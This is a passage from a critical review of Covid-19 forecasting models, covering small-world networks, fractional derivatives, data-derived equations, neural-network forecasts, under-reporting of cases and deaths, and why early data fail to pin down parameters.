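They placed people on a circle and linked each of them to their nearest neighbours, who stand for family and close friends. They then redirected a fraction ε of the links to random people, who stand for colleagues and other distant contacts. In such a "small-world" network, an infected person's contacts mostly know each other, so the virus soon reaches people who have already had it. It can spread to a new neighbourhood only through one of the few long links. The authors argued that if people have few contacts, infection moves from cluster to cluster at a steady pace instead of accelerating.

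In a simulation with 1,000 people, an average of eight contacts each gave the usual S-shaped curve and infected 98% of them. With three contacts, daily cases stayed nearly constant for a long time and the outbreak ended at 17%, compared with 77% in the SIR model. The authors concluded that there is a critical number of contacts, approximately

D_c ≈ 1 + 2/(q τ (1 + ε))

where q is now the probability of infecting a given contact on one day and τ is the number of days a person is infectious. Above D_c the curve is S-shaped, and below it they expected linear growth.

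For Covid-19 they took τ = 14 days and ε = 0.3. They set q to 0.0149, which gives each contact a 19% chance of infection over the 14 days, in line with a study of households. In simulations they then found D_c to be 7.2. They assumed that people normally have five contacts and that a lockdown leaves them with 2.5, roughly a household. Without any fitting, the model resembled the US curve from 7 April with five contacts and the Austrian curve with 2.5.

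With these values, an infected person has five contacts and a 19% chance of infecting each, which gives an average of 0.95 new infections. The outbreak therefore could not have grown even under normal conditions, yet cases in these countries grew exponentially at first, as the authors note. The same problem affects their estimate that locking down ten days later would have given Austria only about 30% more cases. In Dehning and colleagues' scenarios for Germany, a shift of five days changed the total more than threefold.

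In *Infection curves on small-world networks are linear only in the vicinity*, Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi (2021) identified the underlying error. Thurner and colleagues had identified linear growth by the standard deviation of daily cases, which is zero when daily cases are constant but also close to zero when there are hardly any. Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi ran the same model 1,000 times for each setting and found that outbreaks last long only very close to D_c. Below D_c, outbreaks die out, much as they do in the SIR model when the reproduction number is below 1.

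In *Reply to Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi* (2021), Thurner and colleagues said that they had never claimed linear growth far below the critical point, and that one sentence had been taken out of context. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper. Both the paper and its preprint, *Why are most COVID-19 infection curves linear?* (2020), state that linear growth "must occur" below the critical number, and the paper applies this to a case with five contacts and a critical number of 7.2. The reply is more convincing about the threshold itself. Overlapping circles of friends slow the virus, so an epidemic needs more contacts to take off than in a well-mixed population, where the same values give a threshold of 4.8.

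If linear growth needs a reproduction number close to 1, it is still unclear why the number stayed there in so many countries. Containment can lower the number but doesn't explain why it would stop at 1. It might settle there if people become more careful when cases rise and less careful when cases fall. Thurner and colleagues rejected a version of this idea because changes in mobility in Austria did not explain the changes in the reproduction number. But phone data measure travel and miss other precautions, such as keeping a distance. Thurner and colleagues also dismissed the possibility that limited testing capped the number of cases found each day, arguing that most European countries had enough tests by then. That argument does not cover the United States, one of their two main examples.

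### What the added detail can and cannot settle

*Epidemic spreading* (2020), an article from the Spanish group's institutions, describes compartmental models with mobility networks as "the best weapon of the physics community" for forecasting the pandemic. Their main advantage is that a commuting survey supplies the travel flows between all pairs of municipalities, so none of them has to be fitted to case counts. Researchers can also use such models to compare places. *Modelling and predicting the effect of social distancing and travel restrictions* (2020), which combines travel with changing contact networks in Italy, finds that travel restrictions work best early and together with reduced social activity, and that their effect varies from place to place.

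Commuting data leave out some events that spread a virus. One funeral in the Basque city of Vitoria led to more than 60 infections, and Arenas and colleagues had to add initial infections there to their model by hand.

Contact rates and compliance are harder to check. In the Spanish model, six values were estimated from a single series of national deaths, and two of them had a correlation of −0.918, so a change in one could largely offset a change in the other. In the single-population formula for adults, moving the distancing parameter δ across its 95% credible interval shifts the threshold for confinement from about 50% to 61%. The team varied some of their assumptions by 10%, which hardly affected R_t. But they had made a much larger change between March and the journal version, when they halved the infectivity of people without symptoms relative to those with symptoms.

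Later work has tried to estimate the contact network from epidemic data. *Inferring contact network characteristics from epidemic data via compact mean-field models* (2025) reports accurate results on simulated outbreaks and applies the method to Covid-19 in Seoul, although the network's properties and the disease's parameters are correlated there too.

Bellingeri, Bevacqua and colleagues (2024) review the wider field in *The Critical Role of Networks to Describe Disease Spreading Dynamics*, but they still present the linear-growth result as established and do not mention the rebuttal. Other findings in the review have better support. Several studies found that epidemics end up smaller on networks where people's contacts also know each other, and that tightly knit communities can contain an outbreak before it reaches others. In simulations on 50 real networks, the average number of contacts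 predicted an epidemic's spread poorly, while the average distance between people, counted in links, predicted its early speed much better. For example, eight links can join nine people in a chain, or in a star with one person linked to the other eight. The average distance is 3.3 links in the chain and 1.8 in the star, where the virus spreads much faster.

To use this result, a forecaster needs data on who meets whom, which take time and money to collect. Bellingeri and colleagues therefore still recommend starting with a simple compartmental model for a new outbreak with few data.

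## Fractional derivatives, equations learned from data, and neural networks

Contact networks and commuting data add detail to the SIR model but leave its equations recognisable. Other researchers modelled Covid-19 with mathematics they had already used on quite different problems. Some replaced the ordinary derivative in the equations with a fractional one, some used an algorithm to derive new equations from the case counts, and others trained neural networks to predict later counts.

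### Fractional derivatives

In the SIR model, today's rate of change depends only on how many people are susceptible and infected today. A fractional derivative is a rate of change that also depends on the past. Most modellers who tried this on Covid-19 used the Caputo derivative, as does *A fractional-order SEIHDR model for COVID-19 with inter-city networked coupling effects* (2020). For an order α between 0 and 1 it is

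d^α f/dt^α = 1/Γ(1 − α) × ∫ f′(s) (t − s)^(−α) ds

The integral runs from the start of the outbreak to the present time t, and f′(s) is the ordinary rate of change at an earlier time s. The factor (t − s)^(−α) gives older changes less weight, and the gamma function Γ only sets the scale. If cases have risen by the same number every day for 30 days, the latest day supplies 71% of the fractional derivative when α = 0.9, but only 18% when α = 0.5. A higher order α therefore gives the model less memory, and at α = 1 the fractional derivative becomes the ordinary derivative, which doesn't depend on earlier changes.

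To make an SIR or SEIR model fractional, modellers replace the derivatives on the left and usually keep the terms on the right. The equation for infected people becomes

d^α I/dt^α = β S I / N − γ I

The obvious objection is that α is one more free parameter, and nobody can measure it in a patient or a population. The early growth rate shows how much freedom it adds. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections soon grow exponentially at the rate

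g = (β − γ)^(1/α)

With the German values of 0.41 for β and 0.12 for γ, lowering α from 1 to 0.9 reduces the growth rate from 0.29 to 0.25 per day. Raising β to 0.45 brings it back to 0.29. One therefore cannot tell from a rising case count whether memory or transmission has changed. In simulations, lowering the order α has effects that a lower transmission rate would also have. *A fractional order approach to modeling and simulations of the novel COVID-19* finds that orders below 1 delay the peak and flatten the curve, and *The dynamics of COVID-19 in the UAE based on fractional derivative modeling* finds that a lower order reduces infections.

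The order α also changes what the other parameters mean. The left side of each equation is now in people per day^α, so β is no longer a number of infections per day. Some modellers raise β and γ to the power α to make the units match, which turns an R0 of 3.4 into 3.0 when α is 0.9. *Epidemic Transmission Modeling with Fractional Derivatives and Environmental Pathogens* (2023) presents the dependence of R0 on the order as a gain in accuracy, but it is hard to see why the number of people one patient infects should depend on the choice of derivative.

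Defenders of fractional derivatives reply that epidemics have memory. Ahmed, Baba and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Caputo fractional-order model for COVID-19 with lockdown*, argue that an ordinary model does not take its own history into account, and they cite a finding that the waiting times between a patient's visits to the doctor follow a power law. Such a power law leads to the Caputo derivative.

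The power law in the equation above, though, applies to how long people stay infectious, not to the timing of doctor's visits. With γ = 0.12 and α = 0.9, almost 2% of people would still be infectious after 100 days, compared with about six in a million in the ordinary model. The mean infectious period would be infinite. Incubation and the other delays that matter most for Covid-19 are only days long, and a model can represent them with an exposed class or a fixed delay instead of a power law.

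This long tail at least makes the memory hypothesis testable, because an epidemic with power-law memory should fade much more slowly than an ordinary one. By March 2020, China had data on a fading epidemic.

### A test on Chinese data

In *Applicability of time fractional derivative models for simulating the dynamics* (*Chaos, Solitons and Fractals*), Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020) wrote an SEIR model in which any of the derivatives could be fractional. They fitted it to infections, recoveries and deaths in Hubei and several Chinese cities up to 7 March. The number of infected people fell quickly, without a long tail, so they used ordinary derivatives for infection and recovery. But they needed a recovery rate that rose over time in an S-shape, which they attributed to better screening and hospital care.

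Only the deaths seemed to require a fractional derivative. With an ordinary derivative and a constant rate, the model slightly overestimated the late growth in deaths in Hubei, and the fractional version came closer. The paper interprets this as a sign of memory, because a patient who dies today may have caught the virus weeks ago. A death rate that fell as hospitals improved would also explain the overestimate, and the paper already uses better hospitals to explain the recoveries.

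If the right-hand side of the fractional death equation is a death rate times the number of infected people, the contribution of infections at time s to cumulative deaths at a later time t shrinks as (t − s)^(α − 1). The total number of deaths then slowly falls once infections stop, so the equation cannot be a correct description of deaths. Over a few weeks this only looks like slower growth, which is why the fit can improve.

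The model predicted the period from 8 to 22 March well in most places. It failed in Shanghai, where travellers brought in new cases from abroad. Zhang and colleagues then applied what they had learned in China to other countries. For Italy they assumed a larger outbreak because the lockdown came later, and expected that active cases might start to fall within two weeks. The official count peaked on 19 April, four weeks after their data ended. In July Zhang told Medical Xpress that without a way to estimate the height of the peak, the forecast "represents only one scenario of many possibilities".

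The group concluded that fractional models of Covid-19 should be used with caution, because parts of the epidemic may have no memory of this kind. Many others went further with fractional models. *The dynamics of COVID-19 with quarantined and isolation* (Khan, Atangana and colleagues, 2020) used Chinese cases from 11 January to 9 April and a "fractal-fractional" derivative, which has two adjustable orders where Caputo's has one. Modellers also began to choose the type of derivative. *Fractional SEIR Model and Data-Driven Predictions of COVID-19 Dynamics of Omicron Variant* (2022) replaces the Caputo derivative with one whose memory is logarithmic, on the grounds that it suits very slow processes better. If modellers can choose the form of the memory to suit the shape of the curve, a good fit is weak evidence that the disease has memory.

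### Equations learned from case counts

All these models start from equations written in advance. Mangiarotti, Peyre and colleagues (2020), in *Chaos theory applied to the outbreak of COVID-19*, argued that nobody knows the right equations for a new disease, and instead used an algorithm to search the data for them. The method, global modelling, comes from chaos theory, the study of systems that follow exact rules but are unpredictable in the long run because tiny differences in their starting state grow.

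In its simplest form the method needs only the cumulative cases, C. Write C′ for new cases per day, C″ for the rate at which they change, and C‴ for the rate at which C″ changes. The model is a single equation,

C‴ = P(C, C′, C″)

where P is a polynomial, a sum of terms such as C², C C′ and C″, each with its own coefficient. The algorithm starts with every possible term and estimates the coefficients. It then removes the term that contributes least to the fit, estimates the rest again, and continues until none are left. Each stage yields a candidate equation. The team solved the candidates numerically to see which ones reproduced the data.

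The shortcut matters more when there are several series. With three series and quadratic polynomials, each equation has ten possible terms, so there are more than a billion ways to choose the terms for all three. Removing terms one at a time leaves only 1,331 combinations to test, according to Mangiarotti and colleagues' supplement.

The derivatives are harder to get. The team used smooth curves to interpolate the daily counts to hourly values, then differentiated the result. This gives 24 points a day, but only one adds new information.

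Their first model of China, obtained on 5 February, had 11 coefficients determined from 45 numbers, which were 15 days of new cases, changes in the number of severe cases, and deaths. New cases in China began to fall on 6 February after a peak of about 5,000 a day, while the modelled cases kept rising to more than 7,000. They explained that the lockdowns had barely begun to affect the data. Forecasts based on ordinary SIR models had failed for the same reason, and letting an algorithm choose the equations did not solve the problem. The coefficients also have no clear medical meaning, so nobody could represent a lockdown by lowering one of them, as Dehning and colleagues did with β.

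### Chinese provinces as scenarios for Europe

The team then derived single-series models for eight Chinese provinces, Japan and South Korea, scaled to a population of 50 million, and treated them as a library of possible outbreaks. For a country such as France, they started every model from the values of C, C′ and C″ on a date four to eight days before the end of the data. They discarded models whose solutions reached absurd values. From the rest, they chose the model that came closest to the last few days of data as the country's scenario.

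They published the results in bulletins from 9 February to 14 May. On 6 March, CESBIO's *Bulletin GPoM-epidemiologic no 3* (2020), from the group's research centre in Toulouse, placed France between the provinces of Henan and Anhui, Germany between Heilongjiang and Guangdong, and Spain between Anhui and Jiangxi. It put outbreaks in the worst-hit provinces outside Hubei at a fiftieth of Hubei's size, or roughly 1,400 cases. Ten days later France had 6,633 confirmed cases and Germany 7,272. The group had warned in the bulletin that the levels could still change and that cases in Italy had shot up after the first 200.

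By 29 March, CESBIO's *Bulletin GPoM-epidemiologic no 7* (2020) was applying ten models to 28 countries. The scenarios that most closely matched Europe's outbreaks kept getting worse, from the small Chinese provinces to South Korea and then to Hubei. When Italy's outbreak exceeded the Hubei scenario, the team added a model of Italy, which the outbreaks in Spain and Belgium soon exceeded too.

The bulletins support a weaker claim than the one Mangiarotti and colleagues made, that their models had predicted situations "that were confirmed little by little". The method could only match an outbreak to a scenario already in its library, and the Chinese provinces had all locked down when they had few cases per inhabitant. The team acknowledged that the forecasts held only if countries took measures with an equivalent effect. The steady move to worse scenarios was still a useful warning that European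 outbreaks were not under control, as is a case count that overshoots the plateau of a growth curve.

Their forecasts for Italy changed abruptly. Four models based on data up to 25 March gave final totals between 92,000 and 106,000 confirmed cases, with new cases dropping below 100 a day between 18 April and 5 May. A fifth model, obtained a little later, gave 375,711 cases and moved the date for dropping below 100 a day to 9 June. This total may be a mistake, because applying the team's correction factor for Italy as in the other four models would give about 183,000. Italy had 240,760 cases by 2 July, more than twice the first four forecasts and far from either version of the fifth.

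The fifth model also predicted that the outbreak would end on 12 August, with less than one new case a day. In the last week of June Italy was still finding about 150 cases a day. In October the French health ministry's Centre de crise sanitaire (2020) reported that infections in Italy were rising again and that the government had extended the state of emergency to 31 January. Like the growth curves, the model could not produce a second wave.

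### Neural networks and time-series models

Mangiarotti and colleagues thought neural networks were poorly suited to a new disease, because they need a lot of data and do not show how the epidemic works, but many other researchers used them. They usually chose a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a series one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. At each step, numbers between 0 and 1, known as gates, control how much of the memory the network keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it passes on. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output is close to the next value in the series. Even an LSTM layer with one input and ten memory cells has 480 weights.

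Chimmula and Zhang (2020), in *Time Series Forecasting of COVID-19 transmission in Canada Using LSTM Networks*, trained an LSTM network on Canadian cases up to 31 March, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The Johns Hopkins series has 70 daily values up to that date, so at most about 56 days were available for training. The network forecast cases 2 to 14 days ahead. Its root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was 34.83 cases for short-term forecasts and 45.70 for long-term ones. A second network, trained on Italian data and applied to Canada, had a short-term error of 51.46.

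They also forecast that Canada would reach its peak within two weeks and that the outbreak would end around June, with small clusters possible until December. They did not explain how a network tested up to 14 days ahead could predict an event three months away. It would have to use its own forecasts as input dozens of times, and each error would affect the next forecast.

The more basic difficulty is that those 56 days may include almost none of the fast growth and no decline. If the series was split by date, the training data ended on 17 March, and the paper describes growth in Canada as linear until 16 March and exponential afterwards. Each training example pairs a few days of counts with the next day's count. In a rising wave the next count is nearly always higher, so many different settings of the weights fit equally well. These settings respond differently to a slowdown, and no example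 shows which response is right. More days from the same rise would add little. An SIR model fitted to the same days has no data on the decline either, but its equations specify what happens when susceptible people run out or β falls.

A network may also forecast a turning point for the wrong reason. The values inside an LSTM cannot exceed fixed limits, so its output tends to flatten when counts rise far above those in training. On a graph of cumulative cases, this flattening looks like the end of an epidemic.

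*Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Regression Methods in the Problem of COVID-19 Spread*, a systematic review, calls the Canadian forecast's June date accurate for the first wave. The forecast, however, was for the end of the whole pandemic, and *Model-based forecasting for Canadian COVID-19 data* reports 122,392 cumulative cases by 17 August and no sign that the epidemic would be over soon.

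Networks did better over short periods. The same review describes how Arora and colleagues compared three kinds of LSTM on Indian data. The best one, which reads the series both forwards and backwards, had errors below 3% for daily forecasts and below 8% for weekly ones. But an LSTM does not always beat a simpler method. For Iran, *Early survey with bibliometric analysis on machine learning approaches in controlling COVID-19* lists an error of 27.187 for an LSTM and 7.562 for linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs.

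Statistical time-series models have far fewer parameters than a neural network with hundreds of weights. The best known, ARIMA, forecasts the next change in a series from recent changes and recent forecast errors, but it still assumes that the recent pattern will continue. *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India* later compared several forecasts from 2020 with the official counts. An ARIMA forecast for Pakistan gave a 95% interval of 5,681 to 33,079 cases by the end of May, when the country reported around 70,000. A forecast for the United States used Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth curve to the data with a margin of uncertainty. It predicted a peak in mid-July, with about 1.16 million infections and 132,000 deaths by then. The predicted deaths were close to the reported 139,000, but the country had more than 3.5 million cases by that time.

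## What reported case counts leave out

Almost all these forecasts start from official counts of confirmed cases. An infected person was counted only if they got tested, a laboratory found the virus, and someone reported the result. In the spring of 2020 most infected people were never counted, and the share counted changed over time.

### From infection to report

Symptoms appear about six days after infection on average, if they appear at all. When the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* returned to port with an outbreak on board, doctors examined all 1,739 crew members. According to Demongeot and Magal, 1,121 tested positive, and 24% of these had no symptoms. On land, most of these roughly 270 people would have had no reason to ask for a test, and many countries would have refused them one. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in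 25 Countries* covers the countries with the most reported cases. Nine of the 25 left people without symptoms out of routine testing, and eight more tested them only under certain conditions.

Testing rules also differed from place to place. Faranda and colleagues describe how Italy stopped testing travellers and contacts of confirmed cases on 26 February unless they had symptoms, while South Korea was soon testing 15,000–20,000 people a day. Within Italy, Veneto tested widely while Lombardy tested only people with symptoms.

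People who did get tested often waited a long time. In Wuhan, the median time from first symptoms to diagnosis fell from 20 days early in the outbreak to 3 days by its last phase, according to *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 outbreaks in Wuhan, China*.

Test results then had to reach a health office, and fewer did so at weekends. In *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe*, Marsh (2025) found that the weekly rhythm was strongest in Germany, weaker in Italy and weakest in England. German case reports also dipped over Easter and the 1 May holiday and caught up afterwards. Counts by date of symptom onset show no such dips, so the holidays affected reporting far more than the spread of the virus. A seven-day average removes the weekly rhythm, but if it is centred on each day, it leaves out the last three days of data, which forecasters need most.

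Recoveries are even harder to count, because a patient who gets better at home may never tell anyone. Carletti and colleagues call the official recovery figures "heavily unreliable". These errors carry over to the reported number of active cases, which would hardly ever fall if a country recorded no recoveries.

### Hubei on 12 February 2020

The definition of a case could also change from one day to the next. China issued seven editions of its diagnostic criteria between November 2019 and March 2020, according to *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*. On 12 February, Hubei began to apply the fifth edition and to count patients whom doctors had diagnosed from their symptoms, without a positive laboratory test. The province added about 15,000 cases that day, compared with about 1,500 the day before. An epidemic growing at 0.29 a day, as Germany's did in early March, would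 take eight days to produce such a tenfold rise.

Most of the new patients had been infected earlier, since the change was meant to clear a backlog of people waiting for tests. Modellers had no good way to assign them to the right dates. According to *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China*, most modellers of the Chinese outbreak, like Maier and Brockmann, used only data from before the jump. That paper also models the period after the jump, by setting the reporting parameter for Wuhan to 1 for a single day, which reproduces the surge but does not explain it. Demongeot and Magal subtracted the jump from the cumulative count, which gives a smooth curve but leaves out thousands of people who were probably infected.

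### A constant share and a changing one

The reporting fraction, ρ, is the share of infections that appears in the official count. A low ρ has little effect on an estimate of the growth rate as long as it stays constant. If tests find one infection in ten, the count is a tenth of the true number every day, and both double in the same time.

Unlike a constant ρ, a changing ρ alters the growth rate of reported cases, because its own growth rate adds to that of infections. Suppose infections grow at 0.10 a day while expanding testing makes ρ grow at 0.05 a day. Reported cases then grow at 0.15 a day and double every 4.6 days, although infections double only every 6.9 days. With a removal rate of 0.12 per day, the SIR model would give an R0 of 2.25 instead of 1.83. Reported cases can even rise while infections fall. If infections shrink at 0.03 a day and ρ still grows at 0.05 a day, reported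 cases grow at 0.02 a day.

Changes in ρ could be very large. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimates that mainland China detected and reported 3.5% of cases before 19 January and 36.6% afterwards. That rise would increase the reported count by the same factor as nine days of growth at the early Chinese rate of 0.265 a day.

Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, checked these effects by simulating an SEIR epidemic in a population of one million. They varied the testing and estimated R0 from the reported cases. With ρ fixed at 10% and an average delay of 6.6 days, the estimate was unbiased. A steadily rising ρ made the estimate too high, and a falling one made it too low. An abrupt change in who could get a test temporarily distorted estimates of the current reproduction number by up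 to a factor of two.

Correcting case counts for the number of tests requires knowing who was tested. Marsh subtracts the growth rate of tests from the growth rate of cases, which works if twice as many tests would find twice as many cases. But tests can also increase because more people are ill. In the basic simulation by Pitzer and colleagues, tests and cases grow at the same rate and ρ never changes, so Marsh's subtraction would give zero growth for an epidemic that is growing fast.

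A change in the reporting delay is even harder to notice, because the share of positive tests stays about the same. Suppose the delay in Wuhan had shrunk steadily from 20 days to 3 over 30 days. The reports from those 30 days would cover 47 days of illness, so growth of 0.10 a day would look like 0.16.

In Italy, ρ may have fallen at first. Marsh's fits for the period up to 11 March give a growth rate of 0.179 a day for Italian cases but 0.268 for deaths, so cases doubled every 3.9 days and deaths every 2.6. In Germany the two rates were almost equal, at 0.264 and 0.267. The stricter testing rules of 26 February, or a shortage of tests, could explain the Italian gap if they caused officials to miss a growing share of infections. The gap could also have arisen because officials were recording a growing share of deaths, or because infections had already slowed and deaths had yet to follow.

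### Deaths as a measure of infections

Carletti and colleagues proposed to avoid the problem by using deaths. In the SIRD model, daily deaths are the death rate d times the number of infected people I, so the curve of daily deaths has the same shape as the curve of infections. The reported number of infected people is then

I_reported = ρ I = ρ (dD/dt) / d

The growth rate of reported infections is the growth rate of actual infections, I, plus that of the fraction reported, ρ. If ρ is constant, reported infections peak on the same day as deaths. If ρ is rising, they keep growing after actual infections peak, until I is falling by the same percentage each day as ρ is rising. If ρ is falling, reported infections peak earlier than actual infections.

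The authors first checked whether deaths follow the SIRD model at all. Dividing the equation for S by the one for D removes time and gives S = S0 exp(−ξD), with ξ = β/(d S0). The recoveries are a fixed multiple of the deaths, and all the classes together add up to S0. This leaves one equation that contains only deaths:

dD/dt = d S0 (1 − exp(−ξD)) − γD

They fitted the model to deaths in 16 countries up to 16 May and found the fits remarkably good in every country. They concluded that the outbreaks all belong to the same simple class.

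The SIRD model's fitted removal rate γ implies that people stay infectious for 6 days in China, 30 in Italy and 74 in the United States. The virus itself cannot account for these differences. The paper treats the fitted R0 as an "effective" value that includes the effect of lockdowns, and its simulations show that the equation still fits an epidemic with a falling transmission rate. A good fit therefore does not mean that the epidemic ended for the reason the model gives.

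To calculate ρ, they also needed the share of infected people who die, which they took to be 1.2%, with an uncertainty of 0.5 percentage points. For Italy, their values imply that ρ was about 2.5% at the start and rose steeply as testing expanded from the end of March. They use this rise to explain why the official peak came nearly a month late. In Germany, ρ started well above half and fell, so the official peak seemed to arrive while infections were still growing. For both countries, they considered the results consistent with officials reporting only about 15% of infections. The uncertainty in the death share alone widens that figure to 9–21%. The shape of the ρ curve is more reliable, because a wrong death share changes every day's value by the same factor.

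### Missing deaths and late deaths

The method assumes that errors in the death counts were "roughly stationary", meaning that officials missed about the same share of deaths throughout. In Italy that share changed. *The hidden side of COVID-19 spread in Italy* (2020) points out that the country counted Covid-19 deaths only among people who had tested positive. The death count therefore depended on testing too.

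*Estimating the severity of COVID-19* compares deaths from all causes in a sample of towns in Lombardy. They rose from 5,438 in March 2019 to 14,613 in March 2020, an increase of 9,175. By 28 March the region had attributed only 4,712 deaths in those towns to Covid-19, about half the increase. Some of the remaining deaths may have been from other illnesses that went untreated because the hospitals were full. *Functional data analysis characterizes the shapes of the first COVID-19 epidemic wave* makes the same comparison by region and finds that the undercount was worst in the hardest-hit areas and in the early stages. When the share of deaths that are recorded rises, the recorded peak comes later than the true one, just as a rising ρ delays the peak in cases, so deaths in Italy probably peaked earlier than the records suggest.

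Later modellers allowed for this. *Dynamics-informed deconvolutional neural networks for super-resolution identification of regime changes* (2022) estimates infections from deaths, but it replaces the very first death counts by extending the initial growth trend backwards in time.

The bigger problem is that the SIRD model has no delay between infection and death, so some people in it die on the day they are infected. Marsh uses an average of 17.8 days from first symptoms to death, or almost 24 days from infection. German health offices received reports about five days after symptoms began. Even with ρ constant, reported new cases should therefore peak nearly two weeks before deaths, and fitting a model without the delay would make ρ appear to fall.

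This probably happened with Germany. In Marsh's data, the number of people falling ill there peaked on 16 or 17 March. Active cases keep rising until recoveries and deaths catch up with new reports, so they must have peaked later, when infections were already falling. This comparison contradicts the claim that Germany reported its peak too early.

For Italy the delay has the opposite effect. Daily deaths peaked on 27 March, so infections must have peaked well before then, and the official peak in active cases, on 19 April, was more than a month late. It is less clear that testing was the main cause. The growth curve fitted to Italian data up to 10 May puts the peak in reported new cases around 28 March, and more testing cannot explain the three weeks between that date and 19 April. Active cases peaked later than new cases because Italy was slow to record recoveries. Rising ρ plausibly explains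 why new cases peaked together with deaths instead of nearly two weeks earlier.

### An error in the last data point

A reporting problem on just the last day of data can ruin a long-range forecast. Faranda and colleagues tested this with logistic fits for the United Kingdom, France and Italy in March 2020. They replaced the last cumulative count with a random number whose standard deviation was 20% of the reported value, fitted the curve again, and did this 100 times for each country. Early in an outbreak, forecasts of the final total differed by several orders of magnitude. The spread was smaller for Italy, where the outbreak was more advanced. Changing the first or the middle count instead made very little difference.

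Small errors in the most recent counts can greatly change where a fitted logistic curve levels off. The logistic epidemic from the discussion of growth curves, which starts with 100 cases and levels off at 100,000, has 348 cases on day 5, 1,205 on day 10 and 4,083 on day 15. At most one logistic curve passes through any three such points. If the last count is 20% too low, at 3,266, that curve levels off at about 8,000, because the missing cases look like the start of a slowdown. If the last count is 1% too high, the plateau nearly doubles. If it is 20% too high, growth appears to be speeding up and no logistic curve fits. A fit to many days of data is less sensitive to such errors, but the most recent counts still determine whether the curve seems to be bending.

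Errors of 20% were not exotic. At the early German growth rate, a cumulative total that arrives one day late is 25% too low.

Faranda and colleagues also fitted an SEIR model to China's cumulative cases. They took the incubation period and the other rates from clinical and epidemiological studies and searched for the best starting values. The best fit had a susceptible population of 88,000, far smaller than the population of Wuhan alone. This was close to the final number of reported cases, as in the SIRD forecast for Italy. Faranda and colleagues suggest that the counts may have missed most infections or that containment may have kept most people from being exposed.

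A model that matches its infections directly to reported cases multiplies the pool by ρ, the fraction of infections that are reported. For under-reporting alone to reduce Wuhan's 11 million people to a pool of 88,000, ρ would have to be 0.8%, compared with the estimate of 36.6% after 19 January. Containment must account for most of the difference.

They then tested the SEIR model for the same sensitivity by randomly varying its rates by about 20% each day. Changes in the incubation rate mostly shifted the timing of the epidemic, while changes in the transmission and removal rates altered the total number of infections by about 20%. That is far less than the spread of the logistic forecasts, partly because the model started with 50,000 susceptible people, so infections could never exceed that number. The huge errors in the logistic forecasts therefore come mainly from inferring the size of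 the epidemic from its early growth. They still concluded that, without reliable estimates of how many people were infected, nobody should expect a model such as SEIR to forecast the numbers correctly, "not even within an order of magnitude".

### Reconstructing the cases nobody counted

After an outbreak, researchers can use back-projection to move reported cases back to their likely dates of infection. Küchenhoff and colleagues used it for Germany. Epidemiologists developed the method to estimate HIV infections from AIDS diagnoses, as Marschner (2020) explains in *Back-projection of COVID-19 diagnosis counts to assess infection incidence and control measures*. It cannot add infected people who were never tested to the count.

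In *Backcasting COVID-19*, Kevrekidis, Rapti and colleagues (2022) used data from the second wave to estimate the cases missed in the first. They assumed that countries counted cases much better in the autumn of 2020 than in the spring, and counted deaths well in both. Using machine learning on data from after 9 July, they related each day's cases to the deaths on that day and the days before it, ten days in all for Italy. They then applied this relationship to first-wave deaths. The justification is a theorem that, in a deterministic system, a long enough run of one quantity can stand in for the state of the whole system.

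For the peak of Italy's first wave this gave about 40,000 new cases a day, where the official count was below 10,000. The cumulative totals up to 9 July show how much the official counts missed:

| Country | Reported cases | Backcast cases | Implied share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.20 million | 1.89 million | 11% |
| Sweden | 0.08 million | 0.61 million | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 0.28 million | 2.20 million | 13% |
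| Spain | 0.29 million | 2.12 million | 14% |
| Italy | 0.24 million | 1.68 million | 14% |
| Germany | 0.19 million | 1.03 million | 19% |
| South Korea | 0.01 million | 0.03 million | 38% |

The Italian and German figures are close to Carletti and colleagues' figure of 15%, although both methods rely on deaths and so share some errors. Antibody surveys are a more independent check. The backcast estimates that 4.5% of Spain's population had been infected by 4 May, and the Spanish survey found about 5%. In New York State, 10–20% of the population had antibodies in late April, when only about 2% had tested positive, according to *Significant relaxation of SARS-CoV-2-targeted non-pharmaceutical interventions may result in profound mortality*.

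The exact numbers are less certain. Kevrekidis and colleagues estimate that the ratio of backcast to reported cases in Italy was 6.7 to 7.3, but they got 6.1 when they used hospital patients instead of deaths. Treatment improved between the waves, so a given number of deaths corresponded to fewer infections in the spring than in the autumn, which would make the backcast too high. Italy also missed some deaths in the spring, which would lower the backcast.

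The method also requires two separate waves with a quiet summer between them. Brazil had no such lull, and the backcast there produced cases for a period when there should have been almost none. Because the method relies on data from a later wave, forecasters could not have used it in March 2020, when they had only the official counts.

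## Why early data do not settle the parameters

While an outbreak grows exponentially, case counts determine its growth rate and very little else, so models with quite different parameters can produce the same curve. Forecasters in March 2020 would have had this problem even if the official counts had included every infection.

### One early curve, two epidemics

Dehning and colleagues put the growth rate of infections in Germany in early March at 0.28 a day. (Their median estimates of β and γ, taken separately, differ by 0.29.) In the SIR model the early growth rate is β − γ, so every pair of values that lie 0.28 apart gives the same early curve. Here are two such pairs, with the unchecked epidemics that follow from them:

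| | Short infectious period | Long infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| β per day | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| γ per day | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Mean infectious period | 4 days | 10 days |
| R0 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Infected at once at the peak | 17% | 39% |
| Infected by the end | 83% | 98% |
| Cut in β that stops the growth | 53% | 74% |

In both models, infections double every 2.5 days at first. The curves separate only as susceptible people run out, and the difference takes a long time to show. In a country the size of Germany, after 1% of the population (830,000 people) had been infected, the cumulative total would be growing at a rate of 0.276 per day in one model and 0.277 in the other.

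Both pairs give the same forecast for next week, but planning depends heavily on which pair is right. The second epidemic would require more than twice as many hospital beds at its peak as the first. A lockdown that cuts β by 60% would end the first epidemic, with infections halving every 18 days, but in the second, infections would still double every 13 days.

### An R0 of 3, 9 or 20

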